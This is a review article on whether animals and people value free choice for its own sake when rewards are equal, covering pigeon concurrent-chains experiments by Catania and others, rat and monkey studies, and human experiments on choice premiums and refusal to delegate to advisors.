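# Preference for Free Choice and Control When Rewards Are Equal, in Animals and Humans

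## How preference for choice is tested

Animals and people often prefer choosing among several actions to having only one available, even when the rewards are the same. Researchers have reported this preference in rats, pigeons, monkeys and humans. In a free choice, the subject selects among two or more available actions. In a forced choice, only one action is available, or an experimenter or computer selects the action for the subject. The choice premium is the extra preference for free over forced choice when the available rewards are equal.

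Most of the evidence comes from two-stage tests. Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes and the controllability of the environment*, ran one with adults at a computer. Each trial begins with a dot in the middle of the screen. Half a second later, two coloured squares appear, one for free choice and one for forced choice, and the volunteer picks one with an arrow key. After about a second, two fractal images replace the squares. A volunteer who picked the free square can choose either image. A volunteer who picked the forced square sees a grey V above one image, and only the key on that side works. Then the outcome appears, either a large green euro sign or no sign.

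The first press, between the free and forced squares, measures which situation the volunteers prefer, and the second earns the reward. In the simplest block of trials, every image paid off half the time. The 58 volunteers already had some experience of what each image paid from a training phase with equal numbers of free and forced trials. Someone who cared only about the euro signs had no reason to favour either square and should have chosen each about half the time. The volunteers picked the free square 65% of the time.

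### The concurrent-chains procedure

With animals, researchers usually measure the same preference by response rates. In the concurrent-chains procedure, a hungry pigeon faces two lit discs, called keys, that it can peck. Pecks in this first stage, the initial links, never produce food directly, but occasionally a peck opens a second stage, called a terminal link, where pecking can produce food. The left and right keys lead to different terminal links. Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, used this procedure to compare free and forced choice. One terminal link offered two lit keys that could both produce food, and the other offered only one such key.

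A schedule is the rule for when a peck is rewarded. On a variable-interval schedule, the first peck after an unpredictable wait is rewarded, and the waits average a set length. On a fixed-interval schedule, the wait is always the same. In extinction, no peck is rewarded. Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, gave hens variable-interval schedules averaging 30 seconds in the initial links and fixed intervals of 20 seconds in the terminal links, with three seconds of access to food at the end. The measure of preference is the number of pecks on the left initial key divided by the number on both initial keys. A bird that makes two thirds of these pecks on the left key has a two-to-one preference for whatever that key leads to.

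Chain schedules put the pecks that produce food in one stage and the pecks that show preference in another. Catania, de Souza and Ono (2005), in *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen*, explain the problem with the simpler method of putting two food schedules side by side and counting the pecks on each. If one key gives food only for fast pecking and the other only for slow pecking, the bird will peck the first key more because of that rule, so the counts don't show which key it prefers.

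The variable intervals in the first stage help measure the size of a preference. Hanna and Blackman (2005), in *Choice between differing delays and durations of reinforcement*, point out that animals that get one response per trial usually end up taking the same side every time, which shows only the direction of a preference. Intermittent schedules tend to produce partial preferences, because both timers keep running and a bird that ignores one key misses the terminal links available there. However, time spent in the initial links adds to the delay before food, and the length of that added delay affects how strong the preference looks. The two methods can also give different results. Hanna and Blackman used single-response trials to find, for each of 12 pigeons, a short delay to a small meal and a longer delay to a larger one that the bird picked about equally often. When they moved the same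 pairs into concurrent chains, eight of the 12 birds consistently preferred one key.

Comparisons between species need care because experiments measure preference in different ways. Kim, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Choice versus no choice*, reviewed behaviour-analytic experiments with people, many of them in schools and clinics, and found 22 that assessed preference for choice. Eighteen of those used initial links, but in all eighteen the participants chose by touching a card or worksheet or clicking a mouse. A child who touches the "choice" card on nine trials out of ten doesn't necessarily have a stronger preference than a pigeon that makes 53% of its pecks on the free-choice side.

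Pigeons also tend to prefer one side, so experimenters compare the share of left pecks with a baseline, the share when both terminal links are the same. Because this baseline drifts, Cerutti and Catania (1986), in *Rapid Determinations of Preference in Multiple Concurrent-Chain Schedules*, swapped the two terminal links between left and right within each session and used a different pattern on the initial keys to signal each arrangement. If a bird makes 64% of its pecks on the left when free choice is on the left, and 28% when free choice is on the right, its baseline is near 46%, the midpoint of the two. The bird slightly prefers the right, and free choice shifts about 18 points of its pecking toward whichever side offers it.

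Real shifts are much smaller than that. Catania, de Souza and Ono give the usual free-choice effect as a difference of 0.1 or less in the share of left pecks. They compare a difference of 0.05 to what might occur if one key delivered 52.5 meals an hour and the other 47.5. An effect this small could be due entirely to a slight advantage on the free side that the experimenter overlooked.

### When choice pays

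A preference for choice often needs no special explanation, because choosing gets the chooser something better. Niv, Langdon and Radulescu (2015), in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia*, give the example of an airline that offers chicken or pasta and another that offers only one of them. Other things equal, the first airline is the better choice because a passenger is more likely to get a meal they enjoy.

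A simple case illustrates the advantage. Suppose each of two options gives a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A forced option is worth 1/2 on average. A chooser who can see both rewards takes the larger. The chance that both fall below some value x is x², so the larger has density 2x, and its average is the integral of x · 2x from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. Being able to choose is therefore worth 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. This is option value, the value gained from being able to take the best of several available actions. A third option of the same kind raises the average to 3/4, adding only 1/12.

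An experimenter can reduce option value to zero by making both options always give the same reward. Option value is also zero if the chooser can't tell which option is better, because a blind pick is worth 1/2 again.

Having a choice can even reduce the rewards a subject collects, since a chooser can make mistakes. In one block of the experiment by Munuera and colleagues, the forced image was always rewarded, one of the two free images was always rewarded, and the other never was. The best available reward was the same on both sides, but volunteers collected it on 98.9% of trials after picking the free square and on every trial after picking the forced one. So "equal rewards" can mean that every option gives the same reward, or only that the best free option matches the forced one. Under the second meaning, a subject who prefers free choice accepts a small risk of missing the reward.

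Option value is a form of instrumental value, the value something has because of what it leads to. Intrinsic value is the value a subject places on something apart from what it leads to. (AI safety writers often call this terminal value, which is unrelated to terminal links.) The two are hard to distinguish outside the laboratory. Catania, de Souza and Ono imagine a diner who almost always orders seafood and ask whether that diner would still slightly prefer a restaurant that also serves meat. The diner might, but the preference could reflect option value, since the diner may want a steak some evening. An experiment can rule out this explanation by keeping the rewards equal whether or not the subject has a choice.

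### What has to be equal

Even when option value is zero, having a choice can differ from not having one in other ways. A remaining preference can count as intrinsic only if the choice and no-choice options match in reward rate, number and size of stimuli, variety, information, effort, and the prospect of finding something better.

Identical terminal-link schedules don't guarantee equal reward rates. If an animal enters one terminal link more often than the other, the initial key that leads to it produces more food. Goldsmith found that hens clearly preferred two keys to one when the initial-link schedules ran independently. When she linked the schedules to equalize entries, she could not reproduce a preference of the same strength. This doesn't show that unequal entries caused the original effect, but it is a reason to check the rewards animals received as well as the schedules the experimenter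 programmed.

The stimuli were harder to match, because removing one difference often introduced another. A pigeon may prefer two lit keys to one simply because there are more of them. Catania checked this by putting one of the two free-choice keys on extinction, so that both were lit but only one produced rewards. This confounded the number of keys with information, meaning whether the colours let the bird tell a rewarded key from an unrewarded one, and pigeons like informative colours for their own sake. He tested variety separately, using keys that all produced rewards and differed only in whether their colours matched.

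Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, used a neater arrangement. Both terminal links had four lit keys, and only the green ones could produce food. The free link had three green keys and one red, while the forced link had one green and three red. The two links therefore matched in the number and variety of keys and in the information they provided. Cerutti and Catania (1997), in *Pigeons' preference for free choice*, addressed the remaining issue of size, since two ordinary keys give a bird a larger area to peck than one does.

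Effort can bias preferences toward or away from choice, because deciding may be tiring and so may any extra work the experimenter attaches to one condition. Kim and colleagues found that participants who preferred choice could switch when the effort needed to earn a reward changed. In several experiments they reviewed, people's preferences also shifted when one condition had a history of better, larger or quicker rewards. Experimenters therefore need to match past rewards as well as present ones.

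The hardest explanation to exclude is that subjects choose the free side because they might find something better later. They may want to learn which option gives more reward, or to keep looking in case one improves. This preference should fade once there is nothing left to learn. Munuera and colleagues therefore trained their volunteers first and told them that the chances of reward would not change in the test. They also ran a version in which the computer chose at random between two images after a forced pick, so that forced trials offered at least as much variety as free ones. All the images in that version had the same chance of reward, which also made instrumental divergence (a measure of how far the outcome probabilities of the available actions differ) equal on the free and forced sides.

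Researchers infer that choice has intrinsic value when a preference for it persists after they have removed the other reasons for that preference. No experiment observes this value directly, so the inference may be wrong if they have missed a reason.

### Liking the choice and liking the thing chosen

A preference for having a choice is easy to confuse with a preference for an item because one chose it earlier. Niv and colleagues describe an experiment on the second kind of preference by Jeffrey Cockburn and co-workers. Participants learned about six pictures by choosing freely between pairs of them. On other trials, they saw pairs from a second set of six and had to take the marked picture. The experimenters matched each free choice with an identical forced one, so both sets had the same history of rewards. When participants later chose between a picture from the first set and its match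 in the second, they favoured the one they had chosen freely, but only if it had led to more wins than losses.

At that point the participants were choosing between two pictures, neither of which led to a further choice. In the two-stage test, the subject picks the chance to choose before picking any item. A preference for freely chosen items might still produce a preference for the chance to choose. If rewards that follow a free choice raise an item's value too much, some of the excess could spread to whatever leads to the item, including the square that opens the free stage.

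### How value spreads backwards

Models of reinforcement learning, the theory of how agents learn from reward, describe that spread precisely. The learner keeps a value estimate for each action, a running guess at how much reward will follow. After each outcome it computes a prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected, and moves the estimate by a fraction of that error. The fraction is the learning rate. In symbols,

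new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate),

where α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If the estimate is 0.5, the reward is 1 and α is 0.2, then the error is 0.5 and the new estimate is 0.6.

The first-stage squares never give a reward themselves, so the learner updates their estimates using its estimate for the next stage instead. Suppose both images behind the free square have an estimate of 0.5 and the square itself starts at 0. With α at 0.2, the square's estimate rises to 0.1 after one visit and 0.18 after two, and continues to approach 0.5. If the two images have different estimates, the learner needs a rule for combining them. Always taking the higher of two noisy estimates gives a value that is too high on average, which is called maximization bias.

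The square now has a cached value, a stored estimate of how good a situation is. The learner can use this estimate without working out again what the situation leads to. The square has also become a conditioned reinforcer, which is something that is rewarding because it was associated with reward in the past, and a subject may work to reach it. Having several actions available could acquire value in the same way, since outside the laboratory it often comes before a better outcome.

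The choice premium might be a learned value of this kind, which the subject acquired in situations where choosing brought better rewards and carried into an experiment where it does not. It might instead be an evolved drive, which natural selection favoured because choosing usually benefited the subject's ancestors. In that case, the subject would not need to learn it from its own rewards.

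## Pigeons, rats and monkeys

Most of the animal evidence comes from pigeons, and the psychologist A. Charles Catania worked on most of those experiments. Between 1975 and 2005, he and his co-workers tried to remove every advantage of the free-choice side except the choice itself. Other researchers ran similar tests with hens, rats and monkeys. One group found pigeons that avoided choice.

### Two keys against one

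Catania first tested three pigeons with two lit keys of different colours on the free side and one lit key on the forced side. The waits averaged 30 seconds in the initial links and always lasted 20 seconds in the terminal links. After two conditions with no choice on either side, free choice alternated between left and right for eight conditions. Goldsmith, who later repeated the experiment, counted 21 changes of side, seven per bird, and the pigeons' pecking shifted toward free choice on 20 of them.

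A bird with no preference would shift in the predicted direction about half the time, but it would get a perfect record by luck more often than that suggests. If its share of left pecks varied only at random, a low value would tend to follow a high one, so the bird would often seem to alternate. After one shift in the predicted direction, the next would also match the prediction two times in three. Such a bird would make all seven predicted shifts about once in 29 attempts, compared with once in 128 if each shift were a separate coin flip. Still, with only one miss in 21 shifts, two of the three pigeons had perfect records, which would happen by chance less than once in 250 attempts.

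The pigeons' liking for informative colours can't explain this preference, because both free-choice keys produced rewards and their colours didn't signal a better one. The preference also didn't depend on how many pecks the birds made per reward. However, the free-choice side still had an extra lit key.

Goldsmith used the same schedules with six hens, which shifted toward free choice on 38 of 42 changes of side. Five hens clearly showed this pattern, and the sixth barely changed its pecking. Without that hen the count is 33 of 35, but excluding an animal because it showed no preference always makes an effect look more reliable. Each hen's share of left pecks changed by an average of 0.02 to 0.13 from one condition to the next, including any shifts away from free choice.

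On most visits to the free link, the hens pecked only one of the two keys, and different hens settled on a favourite side or colour. They also tended to take longer to make their first peck when two keys were lit. If the hens found having a second key rewarding, they did so despite mostly ignoring it.

Unequal entries to the two terminal links are a more serious problem because they could let a small preference strengthen itself. After Goldsmith linked the timers of the two initial keys, each side supplied about half the food, and the hens shifted toward free choice on 33 of 42 changes. She then cut the average initial wait from 30 seconds to 10 because earlier experiments had found stronger preferences with shorter waits, but the count fell to 28. Six hens with no preference would reach 28 by chance about one time in twenty.

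Linking the timers may also have hidden some of the preference. When a terminal link was ready on one side, the timer for the other side stopped, so a hen had to keep visiting the forced side to go on earning food. The later conditions were short, mostly seven daily sessions, and the same hens went through all three versions in the same order. Recent experience could have affected the results, since pigeons' preferences can shift toward whichever kind of terminal link they have not had lately. The results from the linked version still suggest that hens prefer free choice, but less strongly than the original experiment indicated.

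### Matching the number and size of the keys

Catania and Sagvolden put four keys on each side, so the number of keys no longer differed. Their four pigeons consistently preferred the side with three food-producing green keys and one red key to the side with one green key and three red.

With that arrangement, the pigeons might still have preferred the free link because a green key was easier to find there. When the position of the odd key varied, a bird in the forced link had to find the single green key, while a bird in the free link had three to choose from. In a second experiment, Catania and Sagvolden kept the odd key in a fixed place, so the bird could learn where to go. They tested places where the birds had pecked quickly and others where they had pecked slowly. The birds still preferred the free link in both cases, and the size of the preference did not vary systematically with how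 fast they pecked in the terminal links.

As the fixed intervals in the first experiment increased from 10 to 20 to 30 seconds, two of the four birds showed a stronger preference for free choice. Catania, de Souza and Ono describe a mechanism that would produce this, in which entering a free-choice link gives the same small, immediate reward each time, while food is worth less the longer the bird must wait for it. If the choice is worth 1 unit and the food is worth 20 after a short wait, the free side leads by 21 to 20. If a longer wait reduces the food to 10 units, the free side leads by 11 to 10, which is a larger ratio. But the intervals were always changed from shorter to longer, so the two birds' preference may have grown because they learned the arrangement better with practice.

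Three green keys also give a bird a larger green area to peck than one key does, so Cerutti and Catania varied the number and size of the keys separately, with equal rates of food on both sides. When only size differed, pigeons usually preferred a medium key to a small one, but in most comparisons they showed no preference between medium and large. The experimenters then compared two keys with a single key of the same total area. Pigeons reliably preferred two medium keys to one large key, but they usually preferred one medium key to two small ones.

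The comparison with the large key is the better test of whether area explains free-choice preference. Size made little difference to the birds in that range, so a preference for two keys must have come from something else. The comparison with small keys shows roughly how strong the preference was, since a moderate dislike of small keys outweighed it. Catania, de Souza and Ono later wrote that the number of keys influences preference more than their area does, which fits the result with larger keys but not with smaller ones.

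Cerutti and Catania found that the pigeons' preference required separate keys. A single large key was not enough, even though a bird could get food by pecking it in many different places. The preference seems to depend on having two distinct actions that can each produce food.

### An alternative the birds almost never use

In the experiments so far, all the keys on the free side gave equal rewards, and a bird could use any of them. In *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen*, the experimenters made one free key so much worse that birds had little reason to peck it. They began with five pigeons that had only learned to peck a white key. After some practice with concurrent chains, the birds saw three colours one at a time. Pecking was rewarded after 20 seconds on green, after 40 on yellow, and never on red. This training lasted at least three weeks for two of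 the birds and roughly sixty sessions for the other three.

The experimenters then gave the free link a green key and a yellow key, and the forced link a green key and a red key. Each link ended with the first delivery of food, so a bird that pecked green got food before yellow was due to produce any. The pigeons learned to peck green, and they pecked yellow at well below 1% of their rate on green. One bird never pecked yellow or red in any session that compared these two links.

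All five birds nevertheless shifted toward the free link, although two shifted only slightly and a third soon lost the preference. When the experimenters removed the yellow key for four birds, leaving green alone on one side and green with red on the other, preferences moved back toward their earlier levels. Three of these birds then got the yellow key back and shifted toward free choice again. In total, 10 of the 12 changes went in the predicted direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a result at least this strong would occur about 2% of the time. The true figure is somewhat higher because random values tend to alternate between rises and falls.

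Removing the yellow key also tested another explanation, that the birds were avoiding red. If red had become unpleasant, they should have preferred green alone to green with red. The three birds whose pecking was steady enough to judge showed no such preference.

A liking for yellow is harder to rule out. In training, pecks on yellow had led to food and pecks on red had not, so yellow could have become a conditioned reinforcer. The birds may have chosen the free side because it contained two colours associated with food. Catania, de Souza and Ono answer that if each food-producing key added its own attraction, adding more of them should increase the preference, and it does not reliably do so. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because one extra attractive colour could matter even if further ones add little. A bird that never pecks yellow can be influenced only by seeing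 the key and by what it learned about it earlier, so in this experiment the learned value of the yellow key is almost the same thing as the value of having an alternative.

The small number of birds is also a weakness, partly because the experimenters decided which ones were usable. They left out two pilot birds, one after equipment and programming faults and the other because it strongly favoured the left key. Two of the five remaining birds became too variable to test further. Catania, de Souza and Ono compare a trained pigeon to a biological preparation, such as a piece of tissue, which a biologist discards if it stops working. Equipment faults are a good reason to drop a bird, but erratic preferences are a worse one because a bird that doesn't care about choice might also peck erratically.

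### When pigeons avoid a choice

Pigeons also sometimes avoid an extra alternative. In *Escape from freedom*, Hayes and colleagues (1981) let pigeons enter either a free link or a forced link. In the free link, a red key gave a small meal immediately, and a green key gave a larger meal, four seconds of food, after a delay. The forced link offered only the delayed meal on the green key, so the free link offered everything the forced link did, plus the immediate meal.

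A single peck completed each stage, and a blackout after each trial kept the total length the same whichever link the bird had picked. Sessions began with 20 trials in which only one initial key was available, so the birds regularly experienced both links. They then chose freely on 30 trials. Hayes and colleagues gradually reduced the immediate food from two seconds to one second, then half a second and finally a quarter of a second.

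When the immediate meal was fairly large, the pigeons generally had a strong preference for the free link and always took the red key once there. As the immediate meal shrank, they began to take the green key instead. By the time it lasted a quarter of a second, they were taking the delayed meal in both links, so the two links led to much the same food. The birds then strongly preferred the forced link, though they should have kept preferring the free one, or at least been close to indifferent, if choice had been attractive in itself.

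Hayes and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations for the preference for the forced link. The birds might have favoured one side, so a further experiment swapped the positions of the red and green keys at random from trial to trial. The preference continued, and when the initial key for the forced link moved to the other side, a bird followed it. The birds did not avoid the red key when it appeared alone, or links with more than one key. Differences in the amount of food they obtained could not explain the result either.

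The usual explanation of such behaviour is commitment. An animal that will give in to temptation later can do better by removing the temptation in advance. Commitment fits the direction of the birds' preference but not its timing. The birds gave in most when the immediate meal was large, yet they preferred the free link then. They avoided it only after the immediate meal had become too small to tempt them often. Perhaps the tiny meal made the free link unpleasant because holding back from an immediate reward takes effort, or because the birds had learned how much they would lose by giving in. Both suggestions would need separate tests.

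One clear difference from the experiment with the yellow key is that a mistake lost the pigeon much more food. A stray peck on yellow had almost no effect, because the timer for green kept running. A stray peck on the small-meal key ended the trial and cut the pigeon's food from four seconds to a quarter of a second. A bird might reasonably accept a useless alternative but avoid one that could lose it most of its meal.

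This result shows that pigeons don't value every additional option, even when they can ignore it. It is compatible with the preference that Catania found when the alternatives were equally good. But if free choice adds some fixed value for a pigeon, that value is small enough for one poor alternative to outweigh it.

### Rats in a maze

The evidence from rats is older and less complete. In 1970, Voss and Homzie let rats in a maze take either a direct path or one that offered a choice of routes, with the same outcome at the end. The rats selected the path with the choice, according to *Do monkeys choose to choose?* (Perdue, Evans and colleagues, 2014). Voss and Homzie concluded that choice has intrinsic value, and many later experiments were modeled on their two-stage design.

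A larger reward cannot explain the rats' preference, because the outcomes were equal. But a path with several routes gives a rat more to explore than a direct one and lets it vary its movements. A rat may also keep trying different routes in case one improves. The maze experiment had nothing equivalent to the four-key arrangement that Catania and Sagvolden used for pigeons.

Munuera and colleagues consider Voss and Homzie's conclusion open to debate. Some later research on rats has studied the brain, including a recording study that Scientific American, in *Any Choice Is Good Choice*, presented as evidence that making a choice is itself a reward. The maze experiment alone supports the weaker claim that rats will take a branching path when a direct one leads to the same reward.

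### Monkeys that choose the order of their work

Suzuki tested long-tailed macaques in 1999 with a concurrent-chains procedure similar to the one used with pigeons. He varied the chance of reward, so some alternatives were better than others. According to Perdue and colleagues, the monkeys preferred free choice to a terminal link that gave them only the better alternative, and this preference grew stronger as the number of better alternatives increased.

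Suzuki's result differs from that of the pigeons that escaped from choice, but the two experiments offered different bad options. An alternative with a lower chance of reward doesn't draw attention the way immediate food does. Suzuki's result also differs from the finding that more keys did not reliably strengthen pigeons' preference. The increase in preference with more good alternatives doesn't have to come from a liking for choice, because more good alternatives also add stimuli and variety and make a careless pick more likely to be a good one.

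Perdue and colleagues kept the kind and number of rewards equal by letting monkeys choose only the order of their tasks. Six capuchins and five rhesus monkeys used a joystick to move a cursor and earn food pellets. Each block contained four tasks: catching a moving circle, learning which of two pictures was rewarded, matching a picture to a sample, and matching a picture to a sample after a delay. Each task had four trials, so a monkey could earn up to 16 pellets per block.

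Before each block, the monkey moved the cursor to one of two icons. The free icon led to a menu of the four tasks, which the monkey could complete in any order. The other icon led to the same four tasks in an order set by the computer, which either shuffled them (the random version) or repeated the order this monkey had most recently chosen (the yoked version). The yoked version is the stricter test because it gives the monkey an order it presumably likes and removes only the act of choosing.

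The preference was slow to appear. When the icons changed every 50 blocks, no monkey reliably preferred the free icon over either alternative. Five monkeys then used one pair of icons for about 500 blocks in the yoked version and still showed no preference. After similar practice with the random version, the paper counts six of the eleven monkeys as preferring free choice. That count leaves out a seventh, a capuchin called Gabe, who picked the free icon on 250 of 390 trials, far above chance. A later analysis in the paper does count him.

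Perdue and colleagues then gave the monkeys two more pairs of icons in the random version, followed by three pairs in the yoked version. One capuchin dropped out after the first yoked pair. The table shows the average share of choices that went to the free icon, calculated from their results for individual monkeys.

| Alternative to free choice | Species | First pair of icons | Second pair | Third pair |
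|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random order | Rhesus | 53% | 61% | 80% |
| Random order | Capuchin | 65% | 64% | 80% |
| Yoked order | Rhesus | 50% | 52% | 58% |
| Yoked order | Capuchin | 45% | 53% | 48% |

With the third pair in the random version, all eleven monkeys preferred the free icon, each choosing it at least 67% of the time. The preference was visible in the first 40 choices. Perdue and colleagues suggest that the monkeys had learned a general idea of choice and looked for the icon that provided it. Because the icons were new, it is less likely that the monkeys were just repeating a habit. However, if the same picture served as the free icon for all eleven monkeys, a shared liking for that picture could also have contributed.

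In the random version, the monkeys also had a practical reason to choose. A monkey that set its own order could start with the tasks it found quickest or easiest and so get more of its pellets early in the block. Perdue and colleagues acknowledge this, but think this explanation is less likely because the preference appeared early with the third pair, when the monkeys had had little time to notice such small differences. But the monkeys had completed thousands of blocks by then, and they may have learned that a menu usually led to earlier food. The random version can therefore show that monkeys like to control the order of their tasks, but not that they value choosing for its own sake.

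The yoked comparisons gave much weaker evidence of a preference for free choice. With the third pair, four of the five rhesus monkeys chose the free icon more often than chance by the paper's statistical test, and none of the five capuchins did. Perdue and colleagues write that no monkey preferred the yoked icon in any comparison, but they tested only for a preference for free choice. With the first yoked pair, the capuchin Logan chose the yoked icon on 77% of trials, and Nala chose it on 63%. Across the 31 combinations of monkey and icon pair, the free icon received at least 56% of choices five times, and the yoked icon did so four times.

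Some of those preferences, for either icon, may have been for the pictures themselves. A monkey that likes one icon will keep selecting it, and 480 choices are enough to make even a slight liking look statistically reliable. The best evidence that monkeys valued choosing in the yoked version is the rise from 50% to 58% among the rhesus monkeys, which comes from five animals. Englund and Cronin (2023), in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, describe the experiment as showing that monkeys kept their preference for choice in the yoked version, but that is too general for these results.

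Even in the yoked version, the two conditions differed in more than choice. The free icon led to a screen with four task icons, while the computer's order appeared one icon at a time. Catania and Sagvolden had removed this difference in the number of stimuli for pigeons. The monkeys may also have earned slightly more food when they chose. Englund and Cronin describe an earlier experiment by Beran and co-workers in which capuchins performed better when they chose the order of their tasks, even compared with a yoked order. Better performance would mean more pellets and fewer of the ten-second penalties that followed errors in some tasks. Perdue and colleagues used easy tasks to limit this problem, and the monkeys got most trials right.

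In an experiment by Perdue and Brown, described by Englund and Cronin, capuchins chose between two icons that differed in risk but gave the same overall reward. Each time a monkey chose one icon, the other shrank, and it eventually vanished unless the monkey selected it. Selecting it restored it to full size. The capuchins periodically picked the icon they liked less before it vanished.

Englund and Cronin take this as a sign that keeping a choice available has value beyond the options themselves. The monkeys lost no food on average by preserving the weaker option, so their behaviour doesn't show how much food they would give up to keep it. They may also have returned to the neglected icon for other reasons. Animals often sample their alternatives, and a shrinking picture might attract attention. The monkeys may also have kept the icon available in case the rewards changed. The result fits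 a preference for keeping options open, but it doesn't show whether the monkeys valued the option for later use or for its own sake.

### What small samples leave open

Experiments like these collect a lot of data from each animal. If a pigeon keeps picking free choice over many sessions, even when that option changes sides, that is good evidence about that pigeon, even in an experiment with only three birds. It is weaker evidence about pigeons in general. If only 37% of pigeons preferred free choice, three birds chosen at random would still all show the preference about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). The corresponding figure for eleven monkeys out of eleven is 76%, which would be stronger evidence if the monkeys were a random sample. All eleven lived at one research centre and had already chosen the order of their tasks in earlier experiments.

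Small samples are less of a problem for showing that an effect exists than for measuring its usual size. The pigeon results agree well enough that luck is unlikely to explain them all. But Catania was an author of every experiment here that found pigeons preferring a choice between equally good alternatives to having only one, and an unnoticed feature of his methods could have affected all of these experiments. Goldsmith's experiment with hens provides a check from another laboratory, and the hens' preference weakened when the two sides supplied equal amounts of food. The pigeon experiments control best for the number, colour and size of the keys, while the yoked monkey experiment controls best for getting a preferred outcome. No species has shown a strong result with both sets of controls.

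## What people choose and what they give up for it

People, like the pigeons with the yellow key, can be drawn to an alternative they have no use for. Bown, Read and Summers (2003), in *The lure of choice*, found that people tend to prefer an option that leads to a further choice over one that doesn't, even when the further choice can't get them anything better. For example, a street with a good café and a bad one may be more attractive than a street with just an equally good café, even to someone who would never eat at the bad one.

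A liking for choice is only one possible reason for this preference. The bad café may make its neighbour look better by comparison, just as a clearly worse product in a shop can raise sales of a similar one beside it. People may also answer from habit, since a street with two cafés is usually the safer choice. And they lose nothing by preferring choice when the outcomes are imaginary. Still, Munuera and colleagues point out that people show the preference even in one-off questionnaires about made-up outcomes, where they get no feedback to learn from. At least some of the preference must therefore be innate or learned elsewhere.

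### A second option that never pays

Munuera and colleagues tested the same thing with outcomes that people experienced. In their first experiment with the free and forced squares, 58 adults completed several blocks of trials, each with new images and new chances of reward. The table shows the chance of reward for each image and how often the volunteers picked the free square. It also includes a second experiment, with 36 different people, in which the forced image became better than any image on the free side.

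| Experiment | Forced image pays | Better free image pays | Other free image pays | Free square picked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 50% | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| First | 75% | 75% | 25% | 62% |
| First | 100% | 100% | 0% | 66% |
| Second | 75% | 75% | 25% | 68% |
| Second | 85% | 75% | 25% | 49% |
| Second | 95% | 75% | 25% | 39% |

In the first experiment, volunteers picked the free square on 64% of trials overall, and the differences between blocks were no larger than chance could produce. (Ten of the 58 did a four-block version with 67% and 83% in place of 75%, and their results were similar.)

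In the most informative block, one of the two free images never gave a reward. The volunteers learned which image to pick in only about a dozen training trials, so they knew the other one was useless. They still picked the free square about two times in three.

Free choice didn't pay better in the other blocks either. When every image paid half the time, volunteers collected a reward on 49.3% of free trials and 50.9% of forced ones. In the 75% block, the figures were 73.0% and 75.0%. Neither difference is statistically reliable, but both go against the idea that people picked the free square to earn more.

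Curiosity is also an unlikely explanation, because the preference didn't fade with experience. In the two blocks with higher rewards, it was present from the first test trials and stayed level. In the 50% block it started lower and then rose, whereas curiosity would have made it fall. Munuera and colleagues suggest that the volunteers were still unsure about these images after training and began by sampling all three.

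Individual volunteers differed a lot from this average, though. Forty-one of the 58 picked the free square on more than half of their trials, and the other 17 picked it on half or fewer.

### The price in missed rewards

A preference between two equal options can be very slight, so the second experiment measured how much reward people would give up to choose freely. The two free images still gave a reward 75% and 25% of the time, while the forced image's reward rate rose from 75% to 85% and then 95%. Someone who cared only about rewards would have picked the forced square every time in the last two blocks.

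Preference for the free square fell from 68% to 49% and then 39%. Munuera and colleagues estimate from a curve fitted to these data that people were indifferent when the forced image gave a reward about 88% of the time. That is 17% more often than the best free image did, or roughly one extra reward in every eight trials. The figure depends on how the curve is drawn. A straight line through the averages in the table crosses 50% a little below 85%, which would lower the 17% to about 13%.

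The volunteers knew roughly how often each image gave a reward. After each block, they rated each image's chance of reward on a scale from 0 to 100. They put the better free image at between 70 and 73, slightly below its true value, and the worse one at about 35 instead of 25. Neither estimate would justify picking the free square when the forced image gave a reward 95% of the time.

In that last block, 32 of the 36 volunteers still picked the free square at least once, which Munuera and colleagues interpret as a lasting preference for choice. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people often split their picks between two options that pay at different rates, even when neither involves a choice. Some free picks would therefore have occurred anyway, and a comparison with two forced squares, one paying 75% and the other 95%, would have shown how many. The point where the average crosses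 50% is better evidence, because careless picks pull the average toward 50% from both sides without moving that point.

The crossing point is still an average over the group. Half the volunteers might have wanted choice almost no matter how much reward they gave up, while the other half didn't care for it, and the average would have looked much the same. The block with equal rewards always came first, so some of the drop could have come from fatigue or boredom, but the preference didn't drift within blocks, which makes that less likely.

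The study's largest weakness is how it paid volunteers. They received €40, which they understood as €30 for taking part and €10 more if they performed every trial correctly. The green euro signs on the screen did not add up to a sum of money, so the 17% refers to euro signs rather than money. Most volunteers said that the extra €10 motivated them, but missing a euro sign did not reduce their pay by a fixed amount, and they could reasonably have thought that either square was a correct answer. Munuera and colleagues acknowledge that the preference might disappear for most people or for everyone if each reward were worth enough money.

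### Refusing to delegate

Economists usually attach money to each decision, for example by offering people a helper who would earn more for them and seeing whether they accept. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, made this offer to 50 participants in London who were guessing which of two coloured shapes was the winner.

No rule separated winning shapes from losing ones, and each guess had a 50% chance of being right. Participants first guessed for 120 trials, which gave them plenty of experience of their own success rate. In half of these trials, a correct guess won £10 and a wrong one won nothing. In the other half, a correct guess avoided a loss of £10.

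Participants then did another 120 trials in which they could hand the guess to an advisor, which they knew was a computer algorithm. Each trial had a new advisor with a stated success rate and a fee. Choosing for oneself was worth £5 on average in the gain trials, so a participant who wanted the most money would delegate whenever the advisor was worth more than £5 after the fee, as half of them were.

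Participants delegated on only 29% of trials. When delegating to the advisor was the better option, they kept the decision 47% of the time in gain trials and 48% in loss trials. When they were better off choosing themselves, they delegated only about 5% of the time. Random carelessness would have produced both kinds of mistake, but nearly all the mistakes were failures to delegate.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured the price of keeping control by estimating how good an advisor had to be before a participant was equally likely to delegate or not. In the gain trials, the advisor had to be worth £8.15, which is £3.15 more than the participant's own guess. Overconfidence explains part of this difference, because participants thought they were right 57% of the time, which would make their guesses worth about £5.70. After correcting for each person's belief about their accuracy, the price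 of keeping control was £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses.

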